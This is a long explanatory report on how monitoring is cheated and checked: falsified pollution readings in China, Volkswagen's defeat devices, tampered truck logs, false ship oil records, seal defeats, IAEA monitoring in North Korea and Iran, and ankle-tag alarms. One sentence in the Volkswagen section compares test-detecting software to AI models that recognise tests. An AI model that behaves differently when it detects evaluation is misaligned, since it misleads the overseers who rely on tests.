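A second reading is most useful when it comes from a different kind of instrument, owned by someone else who has no stake in the result. Using a different instrument reduces the risk that the same problem will affect both readings. The neighbouring stations in Xi'an used similar instruments but still provided a good check because their readings remained normal. Comparing stations within a city is less useful if one firm operates all of them and has a reason to favour the city.

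The second measurement also has to be independent of the first. Some satellite-based pollution maps are calibrated with ground stations, so false ground readings can affect the map meant to expose them. Fisman and colleagues rejected one detailed map for this reason. They repeated their analysis with a more basic satellite measure of how much light airborne particles block, and again found no change when cities signed contracts.

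Separate ownership is not enough if the monitored party can offer the owner something. The six firms in China were legally independent of the cities, but they wanted the cities' business. NASA, which supplied the satellite data, had nothing to gain from a Chinese party secretary's promotion. Measuring in a different setting can also expose false readings, as road tests did for Volkswagen diesel cars that had passed in the laboratory.

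Satellites have serious limits as a check. The study of monitoring firms mainly used satellite-based data in grid cells roughly 50 kilometres across, so averaging could hide a real improvement confined to a few streets around a station. The more basic measure had a resolution of one kilometre, which makes this less of a worry. For power plants, the comparison worked for only the 16% that stood far enough from other plants.

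Satellite readings are also noisy. Researchers could detect a 5% distortion by averaging about 1.5 million daily station readings, but the same method could not show that one station read 5% too low on a particular day. Such evidence is better for deciding where to send an inspector than for proving a case in court.

Satellites also measure something slightly different from the monitors they check. A chimney meter records the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas leaving the plant, while a satellite records the total amount in the air above a wide area, so changes are easier to compare than levels. All three studies looked for a moment when one measure changed and the other did not, such as the day monitoring was automated, a contract was signed or a new limit took effect. This method would not reveal a monitor that had always read 20% too low.

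Researchers can partly get around this if they have a period of data they trust. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate PM10 from satellite and weather data, using readings taken after automation. They applied it to the earlier years and estimated that average pollution had been 29% higher than cities reported. The estimate assumes that the relationship between the satellite data and pollution on the ground stayed the same, and that the readings after automation were accurate. The Xi'an case gives some reason for caution about the second assumption.

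China is still adding checks. A national regulation that took effect in January 2026 requires companies to connect automatic monitors to the authorities' network and install video cameras at major monitoring points, according to Enviliance's *China Issues “Regulation on Ecological Environment Monitoring,” Effective January 1, 2026*. Cameras may reveal interference with a meter, but they do not measure pollution. CGTN (2026) reported that the government's plans for 2026 to 2030 also include more satellite monitoring, which could provide a second measurement of the pollution itself.

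In September 2026 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem. In the ministry's new campaign, described in Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026), the agencies first inspect themselves and list the problems they find. Officials will then make spot checks for anything the agencies left out or concealed. These checks are more likely to catch false readings if officials take fresh measurements as well as review the agencies' records.

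## Enforcement cases: cars, trucks and ships

Statistics can show that readings are false without showing who falsified them. Prosecutors and regulators have to name a culprit, so their cases, unlike the satellite studies, show who interfered with the monitor, who noticed, what the consequences were and what the authorities changed afterwards.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the US, the car must stay within legal pollution limits in an official laboratory test. The car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. The law also bans defeat devices, meaning equipment or software that makes pollution controls less effective outside the test than during it.

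In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they used software that kept the pollution controls fully active only during the official test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016, and nearly 11 million worldwide.

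The tests that exposed the scheme were meant to find out whether diesel cars could be clean in everyday driving, not to look for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked for the tests because evidence from Europe suggested that diesel cars were not clean in everyday use. It hoped that cars built for the stricter US limits would show European lawmakers what was feasible. A timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University, dates the request to November 2012. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recalled at a conference that the university's award for the work was about $69,000.

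In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes covering highways, city streets and hills. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars. The table gives nitrogen oxide emissions relative to the US limit.

| Car | Official laboratory cycle | On the road |
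|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

The two high emitters were Volkswagens. The researchers had checked all three cars' diagnostic systems for fault codes beforehand and found none. Cold engines pollute more, but the road tests started with warm ones, which made the high readings harder to explain. The third car's readings were mostly low, so the instruments were probably not at fault. Even so, Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars, and their measurements could not show why two of them polluted so much.

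No matter how accurate the instruments were, repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more good results. AI models that recognise tests pose the same problem.

The university delivered its report in May 2014, when the affected cars had been on sale for more than five years. Volkswagen engineers did not admit to California's air regulator that the cars had a defeat device until September 2015, sixteen months later. In the meantime, the regulators tested cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees gave innocent technical explanations that they knew were false. The company also issued a software update that it called an improvement but that actually refined the cheating. The admission came after the regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. This put the regulators in a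 strong position, because each month without an answer hurt the company.

Even then the first account was incomplete. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that in early November 2015 the agency accused Volkswagen of using a similar device in larger diesel engines from model years 2014 to 2016. Later that month Volkswagen officials told the agency that the device had been in all of the company's US diesels of that size since 2009.

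Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion over the cars themselves. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that the company has put the total cost at more than €30 billion ($34 billion). That is nearly half a million times the price of the university's tests. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud and sent two to prison, one for four and a half years and the other for two years and seven months. The case against the former chief executive, who denies responsibility, was still unresolved.

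The settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to detect its cheating, and an independent monitor oversaw the company for at least three years. The EPA added screening for defeat devices to its checks within a week of first publicly accusing the company. Europe made bigger changes. The ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* recounts that every new passenger car sold there has had to undergo on-road testing since 2019. India, China, Korea and Japan have adopted versions of the scheme. EU governments must also carry out a minimum number of independent tests each year, so a car that passes before sale may be tested again later.

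Roadside measurements offer some evidence that the scandal led to changes in cars already in use. Grange, Farren and colleagues analysed 23,000 measurements of diesel vehicles taken in the UK between 2012 and 2018. After the scandal, emissions from the affected Volkswagen engines changed in a way that emissions from other makes did not. The researchers attribute this to Volkswagen's voluntary fixes.

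### High emissions without a legal finding

Volkswagen confessed. Without a confession, it is much harder to get from a high reading on the road to a finding of illegal conduct.

The ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates from roadside measurements that 16 million diesel vehicles still in use in Europe and the UK have suspicious emissions, consistent with a banned defeat device. It considers a device almost certain in 11 million of these. The estimate covers all manufacturers and doesn't depend on prosecutions, so it complements the record of enforcement cases.

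The first big British court test of such suspicions went largely in the carmakers' favour. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, all of which deny designing their systems to get round the tests. The Norwegian Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that the trial examined a sample of 20 cars and is part of a set of lawsuits brought by about 1.6 million people. The judge rejected most of the main allegations but found limited breaches, for which compensation is still under review. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported in October that the court had refused the claimants permission to appeal. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) announced that the claimants' lawyers will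 ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission.

The ruling doesn't make the roadside readings wrong. A car can pollute far more on the road than in the laboratory because its maker designed it narrowly around a weak test, and whether that is illegal depends on how the law defines a defeat device. That definition was disputed in Europe, and the EU's top court was still clarifying it in 2020 and 2022. The ICCT's 16 million is therefore best read as a count of cars whose road emissions need explaining. Anyone setting up a monitor has reason to write down in advance what difference between test and normal use counts as a breach.

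### US enforcement since 2025

Garages and online sellers, like carmakers, supply defeat devices. Their parts and software disable the emissions controls on trucks people already own, usually to increase power or improve mileage. A 2020 EPA study, cited in CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, found that owners had removed the emissions controls from some 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade.

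The EPA made these sellers a priority from 2020 to 2023. It completed 189 cases in that time, with penalties of more than $61 million, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Only 17 of the cases were criminal, and they led to 54 months of prison time in all.

In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems and to drop existing cases. The order affected more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. The department based it on a reading of what legally counts as a monitor. US law makes it a crime to tamper with a "monitoring device or method" that the Clean Air Act requires, and prosecutors had long treated the diagnostic system, which controls the "check engine" light, as such a device. A garage owner appealing her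 conviction argued that the Act does not require anyone to maintain that system, so tampering with it could only be a civil offence. Senior officials accepted the argument before the appeal court had ruled on it. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, arguing that Congress wanted pollution controls to work in everyday use as well as at the time of sale.

Other steps eased penalties for people already convicted. The law firm Sidley, which defends companies in such cases, obtained an early end to one convicted seller's probation and the cancellation of the seller's unpaid criminal fines (Sidley, 2026). In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted over defeat devices, as Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*. One of them owned a business that took in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling trucks'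 monitoring software, at up to $4,500 a truck. The owner had received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, less than 1% of that revenue. Industry representatives welcomed the change and said truckers and parts makers had needed clearer and more workable rules.

The expected penalty for tampering has fallen, but the ban remains. The Justice Department has said it will continue to bring civil cases, many states have their own bans, and a later administration could prosecute today's violations up to five years after they occur. Prosecutors still pursue tampering that accompanies another crime, such as smuggling.

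The EPA has also proposed to remove an automatic penalty. Many diesel trucks use an exhaust fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, and the engine loses power if the driver lets the fluid run out. In July 2026 the agency proposed to end these power cuts while leaving the pollution limit itself unchanged. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), filed with seven other advocacy groups, call the power cut the main means of securing compliance. The groups, which oppose the proposal, calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from such vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38% higher. The 2% is an assumption, but the groups make a good point about the mechanism, which is that a mild penalty can work if it follows almost every time. Like harsh substitute data, though, the penalty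 would also fall on honest drivers whose sensors are faulty.

### Truck logs that vendors could edit

US truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working period and must then rest. Since December 2017, most drivers who must record their hours have needed an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. In the rule requiring the devices, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration predicted that they would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year (FMCSA, 2015).

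The device was designed to make tampering evident. Drivers and their employers could make limited edits, but the device had to preserve the original record. Employers also had to keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's day, such as fuel receipts and delivery papers, which inspectors could compare with the device's record. However, the makers certified their own devices. Their customers are the haulage firms whose drivers' hours the devices record, so a vendor could attract business by being lenient about the rules, as auditors did in Gujarat.

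Some vendors of electronic logging devices (ELDs) apparently help with tampering. Jeremy Disbrow, an inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of enforcement agencies and industry, says certain devices are built so that records can be changed without a trace. According to Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1*, he added that the vendor itself often makes the change, sometimes during an inspection. Drivers at one 200-truck fleet have alleged in sworn declarations that the fleet's logging provider ran an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours on request, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026).

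When tampering leaves no trace in the device, inspectors have to compare the log with other evidence. In one 2024 case, a log showed a driver off duty in Arizona all day, but a fuel receipt showed the driver was in Missouri that day, 1,304 miles away. Inspectors went back through the log, found the fuel stop entered three days too early and concluded that almost 21 hours of driving were missing. Such checks are slow at the roadside and fail if someone has also falsified the receipts.

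The consequences can be lethal. Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* reports that federal crash investigators found one driver had been on duty for about 47.8 hours before falling asleep at the wheel and killing five people in Terrell, Texas.

FMCSA's main sanction against vendors is to remove a device from its list of registered products. FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) reports that the agency revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024. It has also tightened its vetting of new ones. By July 2026 the total since January 2025 had reached 90, so the agency revoked more devices in roughly the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In its notices, the agency says only that a device failed to meet the minimum requirements, so some of the 90 revocations may reflect technical defects rather than cheating.

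Regulators have found it easier to remove a device than to remove its maker. The company whose device produced the log in the Texas crash lost its registration for that device in November 2025. It then had a second device on the list, which FMCSA revoked in July 2026. Another product revoked that July had already been revoked once and reinstated. Vendors can return whenever they correct the faults, which is fair to honest firms but makes the sanction weak against a firm that can register under a new product name.

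Revoking a device also leaves a temporary gap in monitoring. FMCSA (2025) tells fleets to stop using a revoked device immediately but gives them up to 60 days to replace it, during which their drivers can keep paper logs or use logging software. Most of these fleets presumably bought the device in good faith, but any that chose it because its logs were easy to alter can spend that time keeping records that are even easier to alter.

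Under a newer rule for drivers, in force since 1 April 2026, an inspector who verifies that someone has tampered with a log takes the driver off the road for ten hours. According to Dills (2026), in *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders*, an ordinary false entry is handled differently. If the inspector can work out when the driver really drove and rested, the driver has to stop until they may legally drive again, which can take more or less than ten hours. After tampering nobody can work that out, "because the entire thing is a work of fiction", as Disbrow put it. The rule therefore assumes that the driver has had no rest, which makes it a missing-data rule like the one for power plant meters.

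The ten-hour order looks like a modest deterrent. Disbrow says some of these drivers work 19 hours a day, five more than the 14-hour limit allows, so two days of tampering gain as much time as one order takes away. Ten hours is also about the rest the driver should have taken anyway. The order makes the road safer that night, but the real punishment has to come from fines or, in some places, criminal charges. The order also falls on the driver, although Disbrow notes that employers sometimes force drivers to take part in the tampering.

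### Europe's tachographs

The European Union requires a national authority to approve tachographs, the European counterpart of the logging device, before they go on sale. To get approval, the maker must obtain certificates for the device's functions, security and ability to work with other equipment. Only approved workshops may install and calibrate tachographs. They seal the device and inspect it at least every two years, and EU law requires governments to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and haulage firms. Newer models can also transmit signs of attempted tampering to roadside police equipment, which helps officers decide which trucks to stop.

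This avoids the most obvious weakness of the American system, which lets vendors declare that their own products comply. European police still find manipulated tachographs, however. It is hard to say whether Europe has less tampering, because inspectors on the two continents look for different things with different tools, and a higher count in one place could mean more cheating or better detection. A fair comparison would need equally thorough random checks in both places.

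The case for approval before sale therefore rests mostly on logic, and the Volkswagen affair limits it, because those cars had official approval too. An examiner can only approve what a device does during the examination, so approved devices also need later checks in ordinary use.

### Ships' oil records

Water that collects in a ship's engine room picks up oil. Under the international convention MARPOL, a ship may discharge this water at sea only after treatment has reduced the oil to 15 parts per million or less, and the crew must record each discharge and transfer in an oil record book. Treatment takes time and money, and far from land nobody outside the ship is likely to see what it discharges.

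A US court generally cannot try a foreign ship for polluting international waters, but it can try the offence of presenting a false oil record book to the Coast Guard in a US port. American prosecutors have therefore built their cases on the record book. They can prove that it is false without proving exactly where the oil was discharged, and the evidence is on board when the ship arrives.

They still need to know which books are false. An inspector who boards in port sees a tidy log and working equipment, but the engineers below deck know when the log is false. US law gives them a reason to report it, because a court may award up to half of the fine to those whose information led to the conviction.

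The best-known case began in August 2013, when a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess discovered that colleagues were illegally discharging oily waste off the English coast. The engineer left the ship at Southampton and told the British authorities, who passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard. Senior crew had ordered others to lie to investigators, and some did when the Coast Guard examined the ship in New York. The investigation found that the practice went back to 2005, so port inspections had missed it for eight years. In December 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million, then the largest criminal penalty for deliberate pollution by ships, and the engineer received $1 million.

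The sentence also required outside auditors and a court-appointed monitor to oversee the ships of Princess's parent group, Carnival, for five years. In 2019 the two companies admitted breaking the terms and paid another $20 million. While under court supervision for a false record, Carnival had, among other things, sent teams to prepare ships before the independent inspections, so the auditors saw the ships at their best.

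Awards give every crew member a reason to report a false log, which makes each of them a possible second source to check it against. They also make it riskier to order a junior engineer to falsify a log, because the engineer could earn an award by reporting the order. Some shipowners object that large awards encourage crew to save a complaint for a US port when they could have told the company and stopped the discharge. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one where the managers who would receive the complaint are themselves involved. Awards also depend on a witness, so there is no one to reward when a person alters a record alone or when software does it without anyone on board knowing.

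### Why cases are a poor guide to frequency

The record includes only schemes that somebody detected, and nobody knows how many others are still running. Even some of the detected schemes might have run for years longer if the ICCT had chosen three other cars to test, or if the new engineer on the Caribbean Princess had kept quiet.

The number of cases also depends on how well inspectors detect tampering and whether prosecutors bring charges. An FMCSA spokesperson told Transport Topics that detected log falsification had risen "as enforcement officials have become more adept at identifying violations". In a hypothetical example, 1,000 drivers tamper with their logs and inspectors catch 5% of them, producing 50 cases. After training, inspectors catch 15%, but only 600 drivers now tamper. Cases rise by 80%, to 90, even though tampering has fallen by 40%. A low count can also mislead. Federal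 criminal cases over diagnostic tampering will be close to zero in 2026 because prosecutors have stopped bringing them, regardless of how common the tampering is.

Enforcement cases are also poor evidence of whether penalties deter, because they include only the firms that were not deterred. After Volkswagen's enormous losses, the engine maker Cummins agreed to a civil penalty of $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act according to the Justice Department's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to* announcement. The earlier penalty may still have led several other manufacturers to drop similar plans, but the cases would not show this. A large penalty also has little effect on a company that thinks it has almost no chance of being caught.

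Estimating how common tampering is requires checking vehicles that were not selected on suspicion. Europe's roadside readings come closest, though they measure exhaust and cannot establish intent. For truck logs, inspectors would have to pick trucks at random, without notice, and compare each log with receipts. North America's annual inspection campaign does not do this. In 2026 it focused on log tampering, but the organisers announced the theme and dates in February, about three months ahead, so anyone with a falsified log had time to correct it or stay off the road.

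Researchers could use the American retreat from criminal prosecution to test deterrence, by measuring diesel exhaust at the roadside before and after it. The results would need careful interpretation, because the EPA may abolish the power cuts for trucks without exhaust fluid at around the same time.

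## Security tests of seals and the handling of tamper alarms

Truck logging devices are supposed to preserve the original record when someone edits it, but some do not. Tamper-evident designs can also fail when the device leaves a clear trace and nobody acts on it. Security laboratories have studied the first problem by trying to defeat seals, government auditors have found the second in programmes that fit offenders with ankle tags, and nuclear inspectors have to deal with both.

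A security seal is a device, such as a strip of tape, a wire loop or a fibre-optic cable, that should show a lasting change if someone opens whatever it closes. Examples include the tape on a compact disc case and the wire seal on an electricity meter.

### Laboratory tests

Most of the public evidence on seals comes from Roger Johnston and colleagues at two US government laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne. They tried to open sealed objects without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. An early paper, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covers 79 seals that use no electricity, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The researchers defeated all 79 with quick, simple methods. By 1997 they had defeated all 94 designs they had studied, including expensive electronic ones, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory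 (1997).

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) assessed 198 seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* gives a later total of 244. More than half of the 244 were in use for critical purposes, and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. The samples appear to overlap, so adding the two totals would probably count some seals twice.

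The most expensive of the 244 seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but the paper on the 79 passive seals found that cost did not predict how well a seal resisted attack. It also found that small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of them. *It's in the way that you use it*, an article in the logistics magazine DC Velocity, includes among common misconceptions the beliefs that high-tech seals are harder to defeat and that a seal with an electronic reader needs no manual inspection.

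Johnston (2006) writes in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that no seal is best for every purpose. The choice depends on who might tamper with the seal, how serious a failure would be, the container and its door, and the staff and their training. Johnston adds that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. This is a reason not to let vendors certify their own products, which the makers of truck logging devices are allowed to do.

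Training matters because a visible sign of tampering is useless if nobody recognises it, as with the poisoned Sudafed capsules. DC Velocity lists as a misconception the idea that a good seal takes little effort or training to use. The laboratory totals do not measure how much training helps. Measuring that would require having trained and untrained inspectors examine the same seals.

The tests show that skilled specialists can defeat these seals, but not how often anyone does so in a warehouse or a power station. Many of the designs are also decades old. Even an imperfect seal can expose a careless intruder, and the belief that seals are useless is another of the listed misconceptions. But the results undermine the inference that an intact-looking seal proves nobody has been inside, especially when the intruder would gain a lot and the inspector only glances at the seal.

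### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

The IAEA relies on seals because its inspectors are seldom present. According to figures published by the American Nuclear Society, the agency carried out 13,612 days of field verification across 1,314 nuclear facilities and other locations, or about ten days for each. It had 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place to help cover the rest of the time.

Their purpose is to maintain "continuity of knowledge", which Sandia National Laboratories' training course *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) explains as ensuring that nothing changes between inspections. Suppose an inspector measures the uranium in a drum, seals the drum and returns three months later. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening the drum, the old measurement is still good. If the inspector cannot account for those three months, somebody has to measure the drum again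 because its contents may have changed.

Checking a seal means comparing it with a record of its original state. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the agency uses about 20,000 metal seals a year, each only once. Inspectors send them back for analysis, which shows whether each is the original and free of tampering. Inspectors can check a fibre-optic type on site by comparing a new photograph of its unique pattern at every visit with one they took after installing it.

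According to an older IAEA account, camera film of a reactor shows the refuelling machine moving but not how many fuel elements it moved. The agency therefore combines surveillance with other techniques.

Pairing a seal with a camera also helps when one of them fails. If the camera loses power, an intact seal is still evidence that the drum stayed shut. If someone knocks the seal off by accident, the footage may show that nobody opened the drum. The agency's rules for dual systems require follow-up in either case, but inspectors still have one good record to start from.

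The agency can use all this equipment only with the consent of the state it is inspecting. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a European account, notes that under the agreement it describes, the agency may apply its seals where supplementary arrangements provide for them. A government that no longer wants to be monitored can therefore refuse access or order the equipment removed, without having to defeat it.

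### When a state removes the monitors openly

In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where the agency had been monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods that contained plutonium. It then expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments had known within days that nobody was monitoring the plutonium, but they did not get the inspectors back before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

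Iran reduced the IAEA's monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying voluntary measures under the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme. It let the IAEA's extra equipment keep running, with the recordings stored in Iran under seal. The agency hoped that, if Iran returned to the deal, it could use the recordings to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime.

This arrangement deteriorated even before Iran ended it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that an incident in June 2021 at a workshop for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, damaged equipment and destroyed data. New cameras went in that December, and the agency could not be sure that the workshop had produced nothing in between. At one point Iran also failed to answer requests for access to the equipment. According to the International Crisis Group,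 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that confidence in continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time".

On 8 June 2022, Iran wrote that it would remove 27 cameras and two other sets of instruments, and asked for IAEA inspectors to be present. The inspectors took down the first cameras the next day and left them on site, with their data, under IAEA seals. The IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back in place within three to four weeks. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 other cameras, covered by a separate agreement, were to stay.

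When a state removes monitors openly, the agency knows which ones stopped and when. In 2022 it could list what it would be unable to confirm, including whether Iran had declared all the centrifuges it had made since February 2021. Secret interference might have left the agency trusting a false record. Iran's motives for the removal are much less clear. Gambrell (2022), in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*, reports that the agency's board had censured Iran on 8 June over undeclared nuclear material, so the removal may have been retaliation, a bargaining move, preparation for secret work or some combination. Iran said the cameras went beyond its legal commitments.

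The present gap began differently, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September but declared them terminated in November. More attacks followed in February 2026. Iran has argued that normal inspections are not feasible under these conditions, while the agency says the safeguards agreement remains in force and Iran cannot suspend it.

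According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the last figures before the gap are for 13 June 2025, when Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. A year later the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. A power plant must replace a missing reading with a pessimistic value. The IAEA instead stated that it could not verify the amount, and so could not give the assurance that inspections exist to provide.

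Satellite images are a partial substitute. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what was inside. Because of the traffic, the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the site had been attacked.

Iran allowed an inspection of its Bushehr nuclear power station in June 2026, but by November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. They had also never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat. The United States,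 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The gap in the record has continued even though everyone involved knows about it.

### Alerts from ankle tags

Courts, prisons and parole boards order some people to wear an electronic tag, usually on the ankle. The tag sends an alert if the wearer breaks a curfew or enters a forbidden area, or if it detects signs of tampering. Lost signals and flat batteries also cause alerts. Auditors usually count all these alerts together, so it is hard to tell what share of tamper alerts are false.

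In March 2026, 28,700 people in England and Wales were recorded as tagged. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) cites a government-commissioned review that put the number of alerts at between 530,000 and 3 million a year, or very roughly 18 to 105 per person. Software errors caused 3% to 10% of them. Staff had to review every alert, but they sent details of a breach to the police, probation service or other officials for only 10% to 50% of them. Officials recorded an outcome for at most about a quarter of those cases, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes were "no further action". Some of the alerts that ended in no further action may have been accurate, since officials can decide to overlook a real breach.

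The contract allows slow reporting. Serco, the contractor, must notify officials the morning after a breach, but has 29 to 53 hours from the breach to send the details. In early 2026, it sent them an average of 20 hours after an alert. Tamper cases were handled poorly during the change of contractor. Serco met its target for 63% of visits to remove equipment in such cases in August 2024, but for only 20% in July 2025. It has since improved and met all its contractual targets in March 2026, although the current targets do not measure tamper cases separately.

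The auditors could not find out how often the police or probation officers responded to a breach, because nobody routinely collects that information. They also found about 8,900 active orders with no tag recorded, although some of these were orders that staff had failed to close.

American programmes had similar trouble years earlier. Associated Press' *AP Impact* (2013) drew on alarm records from a sample of agencies across the country. In Colorado, 212 parole officers had to follow up about 15,000 alerts a month, or 71 each. One Colorado parolee, Evan Ebel, tampered with his bracelet, and the device correctly raised an alarm, but nobody checked it for five days. By then Ebel had killed two people, including the head of the state's prison system, according to Newser's *With 100K Ankle Bracelets, Alarms Often Unheard*. Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False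 Alerts, Ignored Alarms* reports that probation officers in Los Angeles County received thousands of false alerts a day and that some officers ignored them.

Records of responses can be unreliable too. Nova Scotia's auditor general tested 30 alerts from 2019 and 2020 and found that the monitoring contractor had not followed the protocol in 20 of them, despite indicating that it had, according to CTV News' *N.S. failing to properly monitor people serving community sentences*. Legislative reviewers in Mississippi could confirm a response to only 25% of key alerts in one database and 15% by a broader measure, but officers may have responded to more without recording it, according to Tallahatchie News' *MDOC electronic monitoring raises response concerns*. The state's corrections staff partly blamed low staffing and a lack of training and equipment.

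Some programmes perform better. The Massachusetts Office of the State Auditor (2021) examined two years of that state's scheme and found no significant failure to follow its procedures. Tags may have some effect even where the response is slow. In England and Wales, evaluations found reoffending rates 8 to 11 percentage points lower among people who wore curfew tags while serving sentences in the community, though a separate analysis of court convictions found smaller differences. Like the nurses with fingerprint readers in Karnataka, some wearers may behave better because a device is recording them.

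### How false alarms bury true ones

A fairly accurate tamper alarm can still overwhelm the people who answer it. Suppose 10,000 people wear tags, and two of them tamper with their tags on a typical day. Each tag detects all tampering and raises a false alarm on 1% of the days when nobody tampers with it. Staff would then receive about 102 alarms a day, of which only two would be real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

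bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate of tampering (0.0002 per person per day in the example), d is the chance that the tag detects it, and f is the false-alarm rate. With d at 1 and f at 0.01, the share of alarms that are real tampering is just under 2%. A more sensitive sensor would not raise this share, because the tag already detects all tampering.

If each alarm takes half an hour to check, 102 alarms a day require 51 hours of work. An office that can check only 30 of them, chosen at random, has a 29% chance of checking any particular real alarm that day. After dozens of false alarms, staff also have good reason to expect the next one to be false, so they may check it less carefully.

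Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave staff with 12 alarms a day, two of them real, and they could check them all. A second reading can reduce alarms by a similar amount. If it clears 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly clears 10% of the real ones, about 12 alarms a day remain, but staff will miss one real case every five days on average. The benefit is smaller if both readings depend on the same mobile network.

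Real alert rates vary by device. Alcohol tags in England and Wales registered neither a tamper alert nor an alcohol alert on 98.3% of the days people wore them in June 2026, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders*. If all 5,130 people assigned such a tag wore it every day, an average of almost 90 tags would register an alert each day. Some of those alerts would correctly report drinking.

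False alarms also harm the people who wear the devices. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism examined records of a state programme whose monitoring centre lost its mobile connection with 895 offenders a total of 56,853 times. The monitoring centre issued 52 arrest warrants, and in 13 of those cases the wearer's equipment was having technical problems at around the same time.

### What a seal needs in order to work

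A seal or tamper alarm needs an inspector who knows what an intact device looks like and has time to examine it. The laboratory tests suggest that spending money on a more expensive seal may do less good than spending it on the inspector. The tag programmes show that false alarms easily use up the inspector's time.

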